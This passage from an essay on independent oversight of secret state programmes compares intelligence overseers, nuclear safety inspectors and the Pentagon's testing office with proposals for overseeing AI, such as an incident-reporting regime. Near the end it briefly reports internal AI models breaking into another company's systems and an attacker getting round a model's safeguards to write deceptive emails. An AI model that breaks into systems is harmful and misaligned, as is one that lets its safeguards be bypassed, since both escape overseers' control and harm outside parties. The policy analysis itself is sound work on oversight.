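According to EPIC (2025), the Board announced on 27 January 2025 that the White House had dismissed three of its members, leaving a single part-time member. The Board needs three members for a quorum. Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025) reported that the remaining member, Beth Williams, said the Board was still doing a limited amount of "sub-quorum" work.

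Two of the dismissed members sued. In May a district judge ruled for them, reasoning that a nonpartisan expert board could not do its job if the president could dismiss its members at will, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a dispute over the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The dismissals were still in effect at the end of 2025. It is uncertain whether the Board has had a quorum since.

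Requiring prior approval gives a government a strong reason to keep the overseer's post filled. American agencies carried on as before when the Board lost its quorum, because they had never needed its permission. In Canada, new authorisations could not take effect without an Intelligence Commissioner, though the government could still appoint someone compliant.

### What the overseers have said about AI

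The fullest public findings come from New Zealand. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley (2026) summarised a classified review he had carried out as the country's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. He found that the two intelligence agencies had been cautious. Both used AI for work such as sorting large amounts of data for human analysts, and neither let it make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. But their guidance was scattered across several document systems, and some of their paperwork described the risks poorly.

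Horsley's account is better evidence than the agencies' own assurances because he saw the classified details, but it is mainly a review of policies and practice. The public summary gives no error rates, and Horsley calls his view that staff understand the need to check AI outputs an "impression".

Other overseers are at an earlier stage. In 2024 IPCO defined which uses of AI it is interested in, with help from a panel of outside technologists, and it now uses the definition in inspections. The definition covers AI that helps an agency apply for a power, carry out an operation, analyse the results or decide what data to keep, including AI features in ordinary commercial software. Applications for powers deserve attention after the Page case, because an AI system that summarises the evidence for a warrant could leave out an inconvenient fact without anyone intending it.

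NSIRA opened a review of AI across Canada's national security work in October 2025. In a letter to the prime minister and 12 other ministers, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), NSIRA's chair said the reviewers might inspect technical systems directly. NSIRA listed the review as in progress that December. CKOM reported that CSIS was meanwhile preparing to try AI for transcription, translation and examining documents.

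Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has published a report on a preliminary inquiry into AI, although it usually has to keep its full reports classified. The office said it did not yet use AI in its own oversight but was exploring the possibilities (IGIS, 2026). Caution is sensible because the office handles secret material, but it could weaken oversight if the agencies start producing records faster than people can read them.

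### Where a warrant stops being useful

A warrant typically names a target and a period. If a judge lets an agency tap one phone for six months, the phone will be much the same when the warrant expires, but an AI system may have new training data, new tools and new users within weeks.

More fundamentally, using AI may not require a warrant at all. Horsley explains that a New Zealand warrant for covert surveillance authorises the intrusion, "not the use of AI as such". An agency that tests a tool on dummy data needs no authorisation. A judge could therefore approve the collection of a suspect's messages without considering the model that selects which messages an analyst reads. Software that proposes buildings to bomb might not intrude any further on anyone's privacy. These laws would not cover a company's internal research model unless a state agency used it.

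Canada has already run into the problem of tools that serve many purposes. In 2024 Noël rejected a set of supporting activities by the country's signals intelligence agency because they also served operations under other authorisations, according to Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026). In 2025 he again held that supporting activities must stay within the authorisation that covers them. Suppose the agency trained a model on communications collected under one authorisation, then used it to choose hacking targets under another and to sort cybersecurity alerts under a third. No single authorisation would describe the whole system, and a commissioner who reviewed them one at a time might never assess it as a whole. Outsiders could not make that assessment in the commissioner's place. Even Lux Ex Umbra, a blog that has followed the agency closely, could only guess whether a newly approved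 activity involved AI.

A law for AI would therefore have to require approval of the system itself, with a list of permitted uses and a list of changes that need a new decision. American medical regulators already do something similar when they approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to an AI device. Judges would also need test results, because British and Canadian judges mostly ask whether a minister's reasons hold up, and a minister can give excellent reasons for using a system that doesn't work. The Dutch hacking refusal suggests that a technical member can spot missing evidence, but the Council of State's ruling shows that even a panel with an engineer can misunderstand a system it has only read about in the file.

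Regular renewal would transfer well to AI systems. The Dutch board weighs concrete results when a service asks for an extension, and it found that the services were collecting more and more internet traffic from cables while it still saw few such results. Every few months, the board could likewise ask an agency what an AI system has found, how often it was wrong, and whether it has changed.

The temporary Dutch law of 2024 also offers a way to oversee systems that change between renewals. For some powers, it replaced the TIB's prior approval with supervision by a second body, the CTIVD, which can make binding decisions during and after an operation. The TIB and the CTIVD now want a single overseer to do both jobs, and the government seems to have accepted the idea for a reform due in 2028. Such a body could approve an AI system, monitor how it changes and order the agency to stop. But the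 services have so far used the temporary law in only 1.5% of their requests to the TIB, which thinks it is too early to judge how well the law works.

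## Technical inspectors inside dangerous programmes

A judge reviewing a surveillance request depends on the file the agency wrote, but an inspector stationed at a reactor can check the operator's records by reading the gauges and talking to the night shift. The United States has put technical inspectors inside several dangerous programmes, some of them secret, because the stakes were so high. Their record is some of the best evidence against the claim that the most dangerous systems get the least scrutiny, though it also includes serious failures.

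### The navy's reactors

One office, Naval Reactors, has controlled the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers since the programme began in the late 1940s. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for more than 33 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the arrangement in an executive order, and Congress later gave that order the force of law. The text, now in the U.S. Code, gives the office's director unusual authority:

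- The same person heads the programme in both the Navy and the Energy Department, and must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion.
- The term is eight years, although the secretaries of the two departments can agree to end or extend it.
- The director controls every stage of a reactor's life, from research and design to disposal.
- The director also writes and enforces the safety rules for crews, workers and the public.

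A director who stays for eight years, and whose office must eventually dispose of the reactor, has more reason to ask hard questions at the start than an official who stays for three and can approve a cheap design and leave its faults to a successor.

By December 2024 the programme was operating 97 reactors and had more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). In 1967 it adopted an annual radiation limit of 5 rem per person, which became the federal limit in 1994. Nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026).

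These are the programme's own figures. Its on-site inspectors report to its director, so they are not overseers in the strict sense, but they do have some independence from the fleet. Submarine captains take orders from commanders who want the ships at sea, while Naval Reactors sets the rules for the reactors and trains the captains before they take command. There is also good outside evidence, though it is 35 years old. GAO spent 14 months examining the programme's shore facilities and concluded in 1991 that the laboratories were measuring and reporting radiation accurately.

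The safety record also covers only reactors, so it leaves out the loss of two nuclear submarines, Thresher and Scorpion, which sank in the 1960s with 228 people on board. The Navy did not blame a reactor accident for either loss, although Thresher probably lost power when its reactor shut down.

In the programme's best-known failure, sailors at a training site in Charleston, South Carolina, cheated for at least seven years on the exams that qualified them as instructors, and the Navy expelled at least 34 of them (PBS's *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (2014)). The programme's director told the Associated Press that the reactors had always been operated safely, CBS News reported. But years of inspections had missed the cheating, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he learned of it only because one sailor reported it.

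Naval Reactors has a much better safety record than weapons plants such as Hanford, although both worked under safety rules written by the agency that ran them. People usually credit Rickover's high standards for the difference. The Navy also had a practical reason to be careful, because its nuclear ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and territories, and one bad leak could have closed many of those ports to them. Hanford didn't depend on access to ports, so it lacked this incentive.

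### Separating the regulator from the promoter

Congress took a different approach to civilian reactors. In 1974 it voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated them. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected civilian plants, while a separate agency took over nuclear research and the weapons plants.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at some power plants in the late 1970s. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it put at least two at every plant. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites this change as an example of a regulator learning from an accident. Resident inspectors can walk around the plant, watch tests and read the operators' logs. The commission pays them and limits how long they stay at one plant, so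 that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. It can also order a plant to shut down.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had access, expertise and the power to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but it hesitated to use that power, and the plant came close to disaster. The commission suspected that the reactor had cracks of the kind that cause acid leaks, and its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001. Its managers let the plant run until February 2002 instead. The commission's inspector general concluded that they had done so largely to spare the owner the cost. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water.

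### A watchdog for the weapons plants

The 1974 law left the agency that ran the weapons plants in charge of their safety. Congress did not give the plants an outside inspector until 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at the Energy Department's roughly 100 defence nuclear facilities. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent, and they have a legal right to "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, staff and information.

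The Board's main power is to publish recommendations that the energy secretary must answer in public, as Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* explains. It can't fine anyone or close a plant. The secretary can reject its recommendations, and did so when it called for better protection against accidents at a South Carolina plant that handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. The Board responded by requiring yearly reports on the plant's safety improvements. It also investigates complaints. In October 2025, it identified 19 ways to improve safety after workers at the Pantex plant in Texas raised concerns about parts that keep nuclear explosives safe.

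In May 2018 the Energy Department tried to limit the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access through Order 140.1. ProPublica reported that the order kept sensitive information from the Board and required officials to speak to it "with one voice". The Board's technical director told a hearing that the order could cut the number of facilities open to the Board by about 70% and keep its resident inspectors out of meetings, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 33*. The Board also objected that the department had given itself the right to decide how much access was enough.

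In December 2019, Congress passed a law confirming the Board's access. GAO later found that the order had been inconsistent even with the old law. In 2022, the department and the Board signed an access agreement that Congress had told them to write.

The dispute returned in 2026. In a letter to Congress in July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) called its access problems the most significant in its history. The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, some of them because of a memorandum from its own leaders. The Board could not get:

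- the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules for two projects at Pantex
- the schedule of "subcritical" experiments in Nevada, which test nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction
- complete copies of reports on safety and operations at the Nevada site, because officials had blacked out parts of them

Officials described some of the material as internal or "pre-decisional". They have a point, since engineers may discuss a fault less frankly if an inspector is listening. But the Board can't plan to inspect an experiment if it doesn't know when the experiment will happen, and a design is easiest to change while people are still discussing it. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the Board still lacked full access in late November.

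The public, too, has lost access to weekly reports from the Board's resident inspectors. Exchange Monitor reported that the Board stopped posting them in July while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive documents. The department revised 46 operating directives in August and cancelled four others. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), legislators asked the department's inspector general whether these changes had weakened safety and federal oversight.

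The Board has also been short of members. A retirement in January 2025 left it with two, one too few for a quorum, and another member's term ended that October, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the Board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations, which the secretary has to answer. A president can therefore take away the Board's strongest power by not nominating anyone.

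### The Pentagon's testing office

In the early 1980s, the armed services both bought new weapons and reported on how well those weapons performed in tests. Congress wanted a second opinion, so in 1983 it created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, over the Pentagon's objections. The director reports directly to the defence secretary so that other officials can't soften the findings first. The president can dismiss the director but must tell Congress why.

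The armed services still run the tests, but for major weapons the director approves the plans and tells Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic combat conditions. The director also sends Congress a public report every year. An early success came in 1985, when the defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after poor results in realistic tests.

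A major weapon can't enter full production until the director has reported on it, but the services can buy a lot of weapons in the meantime. By the time the F-35 fighter got approval for full production in March 2024, its manufacturer had delivered about 1,000 aircraft. The rule would limit AI deployment even less, because a supplier can copy a model to every base on the day it delivers the first copy.

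In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that much of its work was redundant. Five months earlier, the office had issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The latest budget request would cut the office further.

By late 2026, the Pentagon was trying to field AI faster, as Hegseth's January strategy required, with fewer people to check the results independently. The services still run the tests, so this doesn't prove that any particular AI system went untested. But a service that wants a system is now less likely to be challenged on a favourable result.

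### Human control of nuclear launch

US policy limits AI's role in launching nuclear weapons, which shows that oversight does not always weaken as the stakes rise. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use these weapons.

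A false alarm in 1979 showed why people need to check machines. That November, data from a training exercise got into the American missile-warning system, and screens displayed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no missiles. After more false alarms the next year, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and published their findings, so even this very secret system received some outside scrutiny.

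The nuclear launch policy is a counterexample, but it shows restraint more than oversight. The people who carry out a launch order are part of the process, and the policy creates no inspector or penalty. It also focuses more on carrying out the president's decision than on what the president is told beforehand. An AI system that misread a radar signal could mislead a president even if humans carried out every later step. The 2024 national security framework did cover the information behind the decision, but Trump rescinded it in June 2026. The Senate committee's defence bill would forbid AI from deciding to launch, which is firmer than the current policy but doesn't fully solve the problem of bad information either.

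### What these programmes have that AI lacks

Four conditions made technical inspection easier, especially for reactors. AI has some of them only in part:

| Condition | Reactors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable physical hazard | The Navy designs some reactors to run for 33 years without refuelling | Mostly missing, since a model can change within weeks |
| Agreed tests | Instruments measure radiation, and the law sets limits | Partial, with many tests but few agreed pass marks |
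| Accidents that are hard to hide | Outsiders can measure fallout | Partial, since an attack on another company leaves traces but a fault in internal research may not |
| Inspectors with careers of their own | The regulator employs and promotes its own engineers | Mostly missing, since many experts work for AI companies or need their permission to see anything |

The hardest problem to solve may be that the hazard keeps changing. Kwon and Casper point out that an AI system inside a company may call on other AI systems, rewrite code they depend on and start new training runs. An inspector may therefore struggle to say where the system ends, and no single checkpoint will catch all of its risks. Reactors also change as they age, but an inspector would find little difference after a month away.

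Agreed tests require someone to first decide how much danger is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody with democratic authority has made that decision for AI.

Testers can run experiments on AI that they could not safely run on a nuclear reactor. They can give a copy of a model the same dangerous task a thousand times in a sealed environment, changing one detail each time. Software can also record every step it takes. This only helps inspectors who can get the model and the records.

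The four conditions make inspection easier but do not guarantee it. The weapons plants had stable hazards and measurable radiation for decades before Congress gave them an independent inspector. Congress created the Pentagon's testing office to judge weapons that were often new and secret, so someone outside a programme can examine a hazard even when it is new and unfamiliar.

### An incident regime for AI

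Ortega's proposal is a useful example of how to transfer these methods, because it borrows specific rules from nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. It has three phases:

1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, a developer writes a "national security case", which argues from test results that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that case.
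2. **Rapid response.** The developer reports an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If necessary, the agency coordinates efforts to contain the harm.
3. **Hardening defences.** The agency can investigate the cause, with access to the model and its records, and can require all relevant developers to fix the same weakness.

The definition of an incident deliberately includes near misses. In 2024 a nuclear plant in Connecticut had to report that one of its containment barriers had been out of action for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown. The 24-hour deadline also has precedents. Laboratories must report within a day if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours, depending on severity.

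Ortega gives the example of an attacker who uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that nobody could bypass the model's safeguards, so the attack counts as an incident, and the developer reports it after six hours. The agency warns the grid's operator. Twenty days after the report, the agency begins a deeper investigation. It uses the model's records to find out how the attacker bypassed the safeguards, and it makes developers test their models against similar tricks.

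This design partly makes up for the lack of agreed tests, because each developer must write down what its model should never do. But it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on certain basic claims. He leaves open whether the agency would have the skilled staff to do this, and how hard developers must look for incidents. At a nuclear plant, a resident inspector may notice a fault that the owner has missed or kept quiet. Ortega's proposal has no such inspector, and adding one would probably improve it more than shortening the deadline.

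The proposal covers only publicly released models, although Ortega notes that national security cases could also apply to internal use. Without that extension, OpenAI might not have had to report the 2026 incident in which its internal models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The same method could work for a secret military system. Suppose an army claims that its targeting software mistakes an ambulance for a military truck no more than once in 10,000 images. Operators would have to report any such mistake they caught before a strike. One report would prove little, but five in 10,000 images would be strong evidence against the claim, because software that met the standard would make five or more such mistakes in that many images less than 1% of the time. Operators can report only the mistakes they notice, so an inspector with security clearance would also need to check a random sample of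 the images that nobody questioned.
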